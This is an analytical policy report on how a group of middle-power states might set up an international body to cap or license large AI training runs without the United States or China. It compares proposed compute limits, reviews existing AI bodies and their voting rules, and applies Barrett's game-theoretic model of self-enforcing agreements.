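# Membership and voting rules for international bodies that govern AI compute without the largest developers

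## What a body for AI compute would decide, and who might be missing

An international body for AI compute would be an organisation of states that jointly limit or oversee the largest AI training runs. So far, such bodies exist only in proposals. In a training run, a developer builds an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data. *Training compute* is the total number of calculations in a run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A *compute limit* is an amount of training compute above which the member states ban a run, or require the developer to report it and wait for approval.

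A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States or China, train the most capable models. Here, *largest developers* means both these companies and the states that host them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on AI far smarter than humans. The treaty's governing council would at first seat only the United States and China. *Middle powers*, meaning states with enough economic or technical weight to matter when they act together, might not want to wait for those two and could found a body by themselves. An *outsider* would then be any state that has not joined, or any company based in one.

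### Why compute, and where it fails as a measure

Code and data are easy to copy, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports in its primer *Topic Overview* (2026) that the chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeds supply. Very few firms can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore, in principle, count chips as they leave the factory, follow them to a data centre and check what they are used for.

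A rough calculation converts a compute limit into chips and days, which an inspector can count. Analysts use Nvidia's H100 chip as their unit and measure other chips in "H100-equivalents". At its peak, an H100 performs about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at the precision common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that, a thousand H100s need about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, ten thousand need three days, and a hundred need nine or ten months. Some proposals therefore also limit the speed of a cluster of chips, measured in FLOP per second. This second limit restricts the hardware a developer owns rather than the training it does, so a drafter has to keep the two units apart.

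Compute is a seriously flawed measure of danger because better methods get more capability from the same number of calculations. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cited estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The institute credits careful pruning and selection of training data. Parameter counts don't measure training compute, so the comparison does not prove a ninetyfold saving, but it suggests that a fixed compute threshold can quickly become outdated.

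Changes in hardware have the same effect. As chips improve and developers learn to train across sites with slow connections, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the same amount of compute to fit into smaller facilities or to spread over several. Members who want to keep the same level of protection would have to keep lowering the limit. Scher and colleagues accept this and also propose restricting research into better algorithms, which is much more intrusive than a cap on chips and harder to police.

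### What the members would have to decide

Koopmanschap and Barten divide any AI agreement into its rules, its institutions and its technical means of verification, and they analyse only the means of verification. They leave open who runs the controls, what triggers a response to a violation and how members settle disputes. Founders have to answer those questions in the founding agreement, and they can do so decision by decision.

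The first is the compute limit itself. Negotiators can write the opening figure into the agreement, but someone must be able to change it later, for the reasons just given. Scher and colleagues allow changes after the agreement takes effect, and they deliberately require only a few parties' consent so that the parties can respond quickly. The same argument applies to a body without the two great powers, but letting only a few members decide is harder to justify when the states are roughly similar in power.

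The next decision is whether to approve individual runs. The developer declares how many chips it will use, for how long and for what purpose, and someone checks the declaration against the rules. A lower threshold for approval means more of these decisions. Scher and colleagues set it at 10^22 FLOP, which ten H100s can reach in a month. University laboratories would have to apply, and an assembly of ambassadors could not vote on every application. At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a month-long run takes about ten thousand chips, so the applicants would be large companies and the assembly could conceivably vote on each application.

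A body that grants approvals also needs to carry out inspections, since a declaration is of little use if nobody checks it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven provide for on-site inspectors and six for challenge inspections, in which inspectors go at short notice to a place where a member suspects something is being hidden. Unlike a routine visit to a declared data centre, a challenge inspection amounts to an accusation, and the accused state usually has a seat on the body that orders it.

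The same difficulty is greater when the body has to find a breach and then impose a penalty. Finding a breach means judging evidence, such as whether power readings fit the workload a company declared, while choosing a penalty is a political decision. Scher and colleagues mention sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the offending project. A drafter can give the two steps to different people, and probably should at least consider it, because governments that have doubts about a penalty will otherwise be tempted to dispute the facts.

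Like any international organisation, the body would also decide whom to admit and how much to spend. A new member may bring chip factories or large data centres under the rules, or may join to slow the rules down. The budget depends on the limit, because more actors can break a lower limit and enforcement then costs more, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. If members vote to lower the limit without also voting for more inspectors, little will change beyond the text of the rule.

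This list is more ambitious than the one researchers drew up a few years ago. Ho and colleagues described an organisation that would set safety standards, help states apply them, and might also monitor compliance with a future regime. Several drafts from 2025 instead start with a ban and inspections.

### The limits in published proposals

Four of the eight proposals specify a compute limit. They are the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues and three others from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The remaining four focus on verification and don't give a figure. The table lists the limits as Koopmanschap and Barten report them. Its last column applies the rough calculation above, assuming H100s run at 40% of peak speed.

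| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | H100s for a month-long run at the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | about 1,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | about 10,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 1,000,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 1,000,000 |

The loosest proposed ban has a compute threshold a thousand times higher than the strictest. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and about 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Their proposal would have banned both runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal would have allowed both, since its limit is about twice the compute of the larger run. Under the other two proposals, neither run would have needed a licence based on its training compute.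 "A ban on large training runs" can therefore cover models that anyone could download in 2025, or only runs about two hundred times larger.

Those two models are no longer near the top of the field, and outside estimates for the leading closed models are less certain because their developers seldom disclose training compute. Hardware gives a better sense of what is possible. Epoch AI estimated in spring 2026 that Google holds the equivalent of about five million H100s. If Google could use all of them for one training run, at 40% of peak speed, it would pass 10^27 FLOP in roughly six days. In practice it could not, because the chips are spread across many sites and used for other work, but the threshold for even the loosest proposed ban is no longer far out of reach for the richest companies.

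Scher and colleagues defend their low limit because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and a limit set too high could do far more damage than one set too low. The objections are that a low limit stops a great deal of harmless work and is hard to enforce. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which corresponds to ten thousand H100s. A thousand chips are enough for 10^24 FLOP in a month, but their cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container. A body that set its limit at 10^24 FLOP would depend heavily on tracking chips from the factory onwards, because it could not count on finding a hidden cluster afterwards.

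A developer can also get around a rule based on total training compute by training an existing model further (post-training), which can add capability with a comparatively small run. Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capability, however much compute it uses. Two of the proposals also cap computing speed. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre would ban those faster than 10^20.

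### Who holds the compute

The newest estimate of national shares, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (27 October 2026), draws on customs records. It finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries combined have the remaining 18%, a figure that also appears in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). The American share seems to be growing. A Hindi explainer on chips and electricity from the Indian news outlet ABP Live, which also relies on Epoch's data, gives the United States about 78% of the capacity added in the first half of 2026, and India 1.6% of the world total.

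Other measures give a similar picture. An older Epoch AI count of large chip clusters, from May 2025, put the United States at about three quarters and China at 15%, with marginal shares for Germany, Japan and France. Measured by electrical power, the United States had 67% of the AI data-centre capacity that *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified for 2024. Under announced plans it would have 73% in 2030, with China and the United Kingdom next but far behind. These plans probably understate future capacity in countries whose companies announce less, which may include China.

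Compute for training leading models is even more concentrated. A chart by Dror Poleg, with data to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch's database of notable models. The companies that trained these models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China.

These figures don't show who controls a given chip. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, but owners often rent their chips out. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, though most AI compute probably still goes to other users. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's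 compute supply in November 2026 was in rented data centres abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia. That month, the US government began to require a licence for supplying chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. The rule depends on the nationality of the user's ultimate parent company, but it does not yet cover Chinese companies that rent chips in data centres inside the United States.

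Drafters must choose whether the body's rules apply according to where a company is headquartered or where it trains its models. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make a similar distinction between the country where a firm has its headquarters and the country where it produces. Switzerland has nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain by headquarters and one by place of production, while Vietnam has one and four. They add that neither link by itself gives a government control. A member state could therefore have a non-member's company training a model on its territory, or one of its own companies training a model in Texas.

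The members' small share of compute is a nearly fatal objection to a body that aims at a complete halt. Scher and colleagues argue that if only cautious states stop, the others will carry on, and they estimate that even an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. By that reasoning, a pause among states that hold less than a fifth of the compute would not delay frontier development. The objection does not apply to more modest purposes, such as controlling what happens on members' own territory or having inspectors and procedures ready before a larger state joins. Shares of installed chips also understate the influence that the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom have over chip supply.

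### The voting terms and a body of 24 states

A hypothetical body of 24 states illustrates the rules. Its members include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. Taiwan is not among the named members because most governments do not recognise it as a state and its accession would raise a separate legal problem. According to Epoch's figures, the 24 together could host at most 18% of the AI compute installed since 2022, and less in practice, since India, the Gulf states and others may not have joined.

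*Unanimity* requires a yes vote from all 24 members. *Consensus* requires only that no member formally objects, so a government with doubts can let a decision pass by staying silent. A *qualified majority* is a required share of the votes above one half; at two thirds, 16 of the 24 members can bind the other eight. *Weighted voting* gives members unequal numbers of votes, based on contribution, economic size or another measure, so Germany might cast several times as many as the smallest member. The *secretariat* is the body's head and permanent staff, who prepare decisions and carry them out.

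Suppose three developers each plan a training run above the limit. A German company wants to train in Germany, and the members can approve or refuse the run. An American company wants to use a data centre in Britain. The British government can send inspectors to the building, but the company's managers and most of its chips are abroad. Another American company plans to train in Texas, where the 24 members cannot inspect or refuse the run, whichever voting rule they have chosen.

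## AI bodies that already lack a leading developer state

At the end of 2026, no international body could approve, refuse or inspect any of the three training runs in the 24-state example. But governments have founded several AI bodies without the United States or without China, and their founding texts give a drafter some idea of what states will sign. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a mapping of 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Governments had agreed to much less by mid-2025. In his account, they kept the final say at every stage and made soft-law commitments, which are political promises rather than legal duties.

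### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the closest existing parallel to a treaty body without a leading developer state, here the United States. China proposed the organisation in July 2025 and hosts it in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Kenya and South Africa among the signatories. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July.

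By 12 August, the Chinese foreign minister counted 38 founding states of WAICO. Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, notes in the commentary *Интеллектуальное большинство* that none of them belongs to the G7 or the EU. Only seven of the eleven BRICS members signed; India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not. India wants to speak for the Global South itself, and Sytnik thinks it could join if WAICO gives its members real influence over decisions. India might be easier to recruit to a body without the United States or China, where it could have more influence, but such a body would also have less technology to offer.

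WAICO has two organs, a Council of member states and a secretariat. Each member has one vote, and a Council meeting needs a quorum of two thirds of all members. The Council first seeks consensus. If every effort to reach it fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The Russian foreign ministry has published the text of the agreement, and Magliveras (2026) reviews its clauses.

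Together, the two fractions allow a minority of members to decide. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough in an organisation of 29 states, but the correct figure is 14, because two thirds of the 20-state quorum is 13.3. The table gives the figures for organisations of other sizes, assuming that only the quorum attends and nobody abstains. One row applies the same clauses to the hypothetical body of 24.

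| Members | Quorum | Yes votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the minimum for WAICO to start) | 2 | 2 |
| 24 (hypothetical body) | 16 | 11 |
| 29 (first signatories) | 20 | 14 |
| 38 (founding states) | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras also warns that a three-member WAICO could take a decision with a single yes vote. That could happen only if the one other state present abstained, since its no vote would defeat the proposal. The problem is more realistic in the larger organisation, where 18 of 38 governments could adopt a decision that the other 20 did not support. Drafters can prevent this by requiring yes votes from two thirds of all members, counting absent members in the total.

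China has no veto under these rules, so the Council could in principle adopt a standard for large training runs against China's vote, but this is hard to imagine in practice. The Chinese government hosts the headquarters and acts as depositary, keeping the treaty and the states' ratifications. Sytnik points out that equal votes also don't give members an equal part in preparing decisions. Members must consider regional balance when they choose the Council's chair and form the secretariat, but the agreement does not require posts to rotate between regions or provide for a permanent group of independent experts. If China lost an important vote, it could leave on a year's notice.

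Funding may further strengthen the host's position. According to Magliveras, the Council will base annual contributions on the Universal Postal Union's classes, which range from rich countries to the least developed. It can also accept money from governments, companies and individuals, as long as this does not distort WAICO's purposes. But Sytnik finds no limit on how much one donor may give, no compulsory public register of donations and no separate procedure for conflicts of interest. A state with one vote in 38 could therefore pay for most of the secretariat's work.

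WAICO has no power to limit compute. Its functions include matching supply and demand for AI among its members, building their skills, coordinating national strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source work. It covers only civilian AI, so a military training run would fall outside its remit. Members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce legally binding principles, but for now the only concrete duty he describes is paying the annual contribution.

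However, The Business Times' opinion piece *Waico* argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without any official authority. It could do so through what it supplies. The Chinese government has promised developing countries centres for applying AI and 5,000 places on training programmes, and 30 states a weather-warning system. A foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) said that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. Sytnik adds that China already writes its national standards into contracts and aid programmes. Members could end up following common standards because they use the same equipment, even if the Council never votes on them.

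The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), and the Russian government accepted it later that month, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date of entry into force, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and names no third ratifying state, so this is probably only the date of the decree. Magliveras sees the low number as a gamble because it lets WAICO begin early, but some members may consider leaving if few other signatories ratify.

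### The UN panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. All 193 member states, including the United States and China, can take part in the Dialogue, but it has no power to bind them. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, consisted of plenary debates on four themes, which companies, academics and civil society also attended. The Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

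The United States put little political weight behind the event. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country took part "at the working level". A senior adviser from the White House science office spoke about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. A month earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a leading model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. To join an international body that approves training runs, the United States would have to accept a form of control that it has just rejected in domestic policy.

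In the more than 1,500 written submissions received before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. This makes it harder to recruit members for a compute body, since many governments are more worried about getting too little AI than about other countries training too much. Governments' interest in capacity building also helps explain why WAICO gathered 38 founding states so quickly. A body that offers only limits and inspections would probably attract fewer states, so its founders may need to add something that poorer states want, such as access to computing or help with testing models.

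The scientific panel has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year remit. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva. They made no policy recommendations because they feared this would politicise the panel's evidence. Magliveras considers what might happen if the UN asked the panel to draft a legal instrument, but the co-chairs' position makes that look unlikely.

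The panel could still give a compute body a source of evidence that no member controls. Governments that disagree about lowering a compute limit could at least start from the same assessment of what current models can do. But the panel warns in its report that by the time the scientific evidence policymakers need is clear, it may be too late to act. An annual report is also slow when, by the panel's account, the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months.

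### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) describes the convention as the first legally binding global treaty on AI. Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence* reported that the United Kingdom, the EU and the United States signed. China has not signed.

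A state that signs the treaty must also ratify it, usually with its parliament's approval, to become a party. In August 2026, nearly two years after the ceremony, Magliveras reported that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and that none had ratified. The signatories, which included the United States and European governments, were therefore not bound by it. The EU had started its own procedure. The European Commission's *ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) accompanied a proposal that the EU formally conclude the convention.

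The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. WAICO needs only three, from any signatories, and obtained China's within four months. WAICO's agreement is also easier to ratify because it requires very little of a government, while a state that ratifies the convention accepts legal duties to protect people affected by AI and may have to change its laws first. A compute agreement would require even more, since it would let foreign inspectors into commercial data centres. Its drafters should expect ratification to take years in some parliaments, even where the government was keen to sign.

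Once the convention is in force, its parties would meet in a conference to oversee how they apply it. The convention would not give them any control over compute. Its obligations concern the effects of AI on people's rights, whatever the size of the training run, and parties can fulfil them through legislation, administrative measures or other means.

### Pax Silica and the safety institutes

The United States leads its own group, Pax Silica, which does not include China. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. States join by signing a non-binding declaration. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate joint statement. Founders of a compute body could also use a joint statement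 to work with Taiwan's chip industry without first settling whether Taiwan can sign a treaty.

Of the groups discussed here, Pax Silica comes closest to controlling compute. Tanner and colleagues describe a planned platform that would certify the origin of semiconductors, AI equipment and critical minerals and connect with the tracking systems of customs authorities, ports and shippers. A pilot is due to begin with Panama's ports and customs authorities. The State Department expects to fund three cooperative agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million.

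The plan aims to speed up shipments and does not restrict what buyers may do with the chips. But a compute body would need much the same records, particularly if it set a low limit. Its members would have to decide whether to build their own system or ask the United States for access to its system. Access would be cheaper, but the United States could then cut off the inspectors' data whenever it disliked a decision.

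Membership of Pax Silica may also come with conditions. Kazakhstan joined in June and then became a founding member of WAICO, whose agreement does not forbid belonging to both. According to Sytnik, the US government has since drafted a warning that states could lose their place in Pax Silica if they also join the competing Chinese system. The warning remains a draft, and Pax Silica has no established procedure for expelling members. Such a warning would not clearly apply to a body without China, but Germany and the Netherlands would belong to both Pax Silica and the new body in the 24-state example, and they would want to know in advance whether the US government might make them choose.

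The United States convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, but not China. The institutes are government offices that test AI models or develop ways of testing them. The network has no founding treaty, so it cannot require companies to submit models or members to act on test results.

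The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, obtained access to models through its own agreements with developers. It signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the new executive order will connect to this testing or run alongside it. An institute in one of the 24 states could negotiate similar agreements, but the companies could refuse. Even if the companies agreed, the testers would see a finished model, and the body would have no say in whether the training run went ahead.

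### The US-China dialogue

On 26 September 2026, the United States and China announced a government-to-government dialogue on AI. It includes only the two leading developer states. Axios also reported a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026).

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) reports that in May the US Treasury secretary spoke of a joint protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. According to the article, governments with very different political systems worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators cannot control. It predicts that cooperation will begin with narrow, practical measures,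 as it did in civil aviation and nuclear safety.

An agreement between the United States and China would be much easier to conclude than one among 24 states, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also start with those two. But if they agreed on a compute limit, the 24 middle powers would have no vote on the figure, despite their influence over chip supply. That is a reason for the middle powers to settle their own position first. Doing so does not require a treaty body, and regular meetings might work just as well.

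### Where compute thresholds already exist

None of these bodies has set a compute threshold. Governments have done so in domestic rules, and the EU has its own rules for AI models. According to GCSP, South Korea identifies high-performance systems by a combination of compute, capability and social impact, with about 10^26 FLOP as a reference point. A Chinese standards framework has a special tier for advanced systems near the same figure. In the United States, two members of Congress released a discussion draft with a comparable threshold in June 2026.

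By the rough calculation used earlier, 100,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10^26 FLOP. This threshold is a hundred times the one Scher and colleagues propose for a ban and a tenth of the loosest one proposed. The national thresholds are also milder in effect, since they trigger closer scrutiny of models and do not prohibit training. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank whose report the GCSP article presents, considers a band from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP achievable as an international reference, provided that governments review it as algorithms improve and use it only for the four dangers. A duty to report runs above 10^26 FLOP would be a fairly easy opening offer for the 24 states, because South Korea already uses that threshold, but it would leave out most of the runs that worry advocates of a strict limit.

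The table compares the existing bodies. A state counts as bound only if it has accepted a legal duty.

| Body | Who is in and who is out | How it decides | What it can bind members to | Power over compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 founding states, including China and Russia; no United States, G7 or EU state | Consensus, then two thirds of members present and voting; one vote each | Budget contributions; further duties would need new decisions | None |
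| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Debate, without binding decisions | Nothing | None |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all UN regions | Publishes findings, without recommendations | Nothing | None |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States; no China | Technical cooperation, without a treaty | Nothing | None; members test models |
| Council of Europe convention | Signatories include the United Kingdom, the EU and the United States; no China | Conference of the parties, once in force | Human rights duties for states that ratify; none had by August 2026 | None |
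| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States; no China | Non-binding declaration; the US State Department coordinates | Nothing | None yet; pilot for tracking shipments planned |
| US-China dialogue | The United States and China; everyone else out | Agreement between the two governments | No legal duty announced | None |

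## Which tasks need the largest developers inside

No existing AI body has power over compute, so the founders of a new one would have no example to copy. They can test each proposed task by asking whether members would still get most of what they wanted if the most capable state ignored the body. Some tasks pass this test, but a worldwide limit on training fails it, because members would be fully bound by the limit and the largest training run would go ahead anyway.

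### Whose effort decides the result

A *global public good* benefits every country, including those that contribute nothing to it. In his book *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorts such goods by whose effort decides the result. Carnegie Council's announcement of a talk on the book, *Why Cooperate?* (2007), gives his examples. Deflecting an asteroid takes a *single best effort*, because one capable country can do it for everyone. Eradicating polio depends on the *weakest link*, because the virus can spread again from one country where vaccination failed. Slowing climate change depends on the *aggregate effort* of all countries, although some matter far more than others. A review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, notes that the world can cut emissions without Monaco and Montenegro.

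Barrett gives a separate chapter to *mutual restraint*, in which states agree on what not to do. Limits on AI training are a form of mutual restraint, but the other patterns still help a drafter, because the benefits of restraint can add up across states or depend on whichever state restrains itself least. The table applies the patterns to four tasks.

| Task | Whose effort decides the result | If the most capable state ignores it |
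|---|---|---|
| Shared risk assessment | The best-informed team of assessors | Members still get an assessment, with gaps on unreleased models |
| Rules for models sold in members' markets | Each member's own regulators | The rules still work at home, but harm can arrive from abroad |
| Limits on members' own runs | All members together | Members keep part of the benefit and bear the whole cost |
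| Worldwide cap on the largest run | The capable state that restrains itself least | The largest run goes ahead |

### Risk assessment and market rules

One competent team can assess the risks for everybody. The British AI safety institute published the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). Governments took part without giving up any control over training, and a body of 24 states could produce a similar report.

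If the leading state stayed away, the assessors would mainly lose information. Like the existing safety institutes, they would depend on developers for access to models, and that access can end suddenly. *Middle Power AI Agency*, from the American think tank Brookings, describes a US export-control directive of June 2026 that required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A testing institute in one of the 24 states would have had to stop testing them, whatever its budget or voting rules.

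Even with full access, the assessors could give warnings but no guarantees. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's view that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Governments that want to act on an assessment therefore need to agree beforehand on what evidence would convince them.

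Rules for models sold in members' markets also pass the test fairly well. As Scholefield and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act already classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. A company that wants European customers has to follow the Act's rules whether or not the US government agrees to them. The 24 states could set joint conditions in the same way, if their combined market was large enough to justify the effort of complying.

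But such rules protect members only from what companies sell to them. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects to closed groups of states because a biological weapon designed with a leading model's help threatens people everywhere, whether or not their governments belong. Models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download create a further gap. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of these "open-weight" models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. If members kept a closed model off their market because of what it could do, they should expect a downloadable model of similar overall ability about four months later. The files are also easy to copy, since the weights of the top open models come to around one terabyte, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026).

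### Limits on members' own runs

Limits on members' own training runs are a harder case, because every state benefits when one state restrains its developers, but only that state bears the loss. Barrett's model of international agreements makes this problem precise. Suppose each of the 24 states decides whether to restrain its own developers. A state that does so loses 1 unit in business and research. Its restraint also gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 0.3 units, because fewer dangerous runs mean fewer accidents and stolen models that could affect everyone.

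A state that restrains itself alone gives up 1 and gets back 0.3, a net loss of 0.7. If all 24 states restrain themselves, each gives up 1 and gets back 24 × 0.3 = 7.2, a net gain of 6.2. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma because every state would prefer restraint by all to restraint by none, but each would do even better if the other 23 restrained themselves and it did not.

Since nobody can force a sovereign state to stay in a treaty, Barrett looks for *self-enforcing* agreements, in which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In a group of *k* states, each member gains 0.3*k* − 1. Three members would each lose 0.1, so they would give up restraint, but four would each gain 0.2. If one of the four left, the other three would give up restraint, and the state that left would get nothing instead of 0.2, so it stays.

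A fifth state has no such reason to join. As an outsider it receives 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 without contributing, while as a member it would receive 1.5 and contribute 1, for a net gain of 0.5. The group therefore stops growing at four. Each of the 20 outsiders gains six times as much as each member, and the 24 states together gain only a sixth of what they would under full cooperation.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation in this way, as the economist Mancur Olson had conjectured. Depending on the problem, three countries may be too many or 200 may still count as small. The table shows how the stable group changes in a world of 24 identical states when the benefit of restraint varies and its cost stays at 1.

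| Benefit to every state when one state restrains itself | Size of the stable group | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Gain per state if all 24 take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 13.4 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.12 | 9 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 1.88 |
| 0.045 | 23 | 0.035 | 1.035 | 0.08 |

The bottom row is the only one where nearly everyone joins, and full cooperation there would achieve very little. A long list of members is therefore weak evidence that an agreement works. WAICO fits this pattern, with 38 founding states and an agreement that requires them to do little more than pay an annual contribution.

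A drafter could encourage states to join by adding benefits reserved for members, which the model leaves out. In the example, joining leaves a state 0.7 worse off, however many others have joined. If members had access to a shared computing centre worth 0.8 to each, the fifth state would get 1.3 by joining and 1.2 by staying out, so it would join, and so would all the others. Penalties for outsiders could have the same effect if they reduced an outsider's payoff by more than 0.7 and members were willing to impose them.

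The states in the model are also identical, which is far from true of AI. Most of the 24 have no developer that could exceed a high compute limit, so their restraint would have no effect on them or anyone else. The developers in the few that do are some way behind the leaders. Mistral Medium 3, from the French company Mistral AI, scored about 135 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in May 2025, three weeks after OpenAI's o3 scored about 147. Epoch AI's index combines results from many tests into a single score. The United Kingdom is a partial exception, because Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's Gemini models as both American and British. A British limit could affect some of Google's work but would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI free to continue.

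If the United States ignored the limits, the 24 states would still gain some control over their own territory and some practice at inspections. But the limits would not slow frontier AI development, and the agreement should not include a claim that they would.

### Why a worldwide cap is different

A worldwide cap on the largest training run follows the weakest-link pattern. If 40 states obey the cap and one capable state does not, the largest run will be as large as that state chooses to make it. In polio eradication, the weakest link is often a poor country that others can help with money and vaccines, but here it would be one of the richest and most powerful states, which doesn't need their aid.

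This changes the payoffs in Barrett's model. As long as the leading state continues, restraint by one more small state adds nothing, rather than 0.3 for everyone, so each of the 24 members would give up 1 and gain nothing in return. Adding a 25th or 30th small member would not improve the result.

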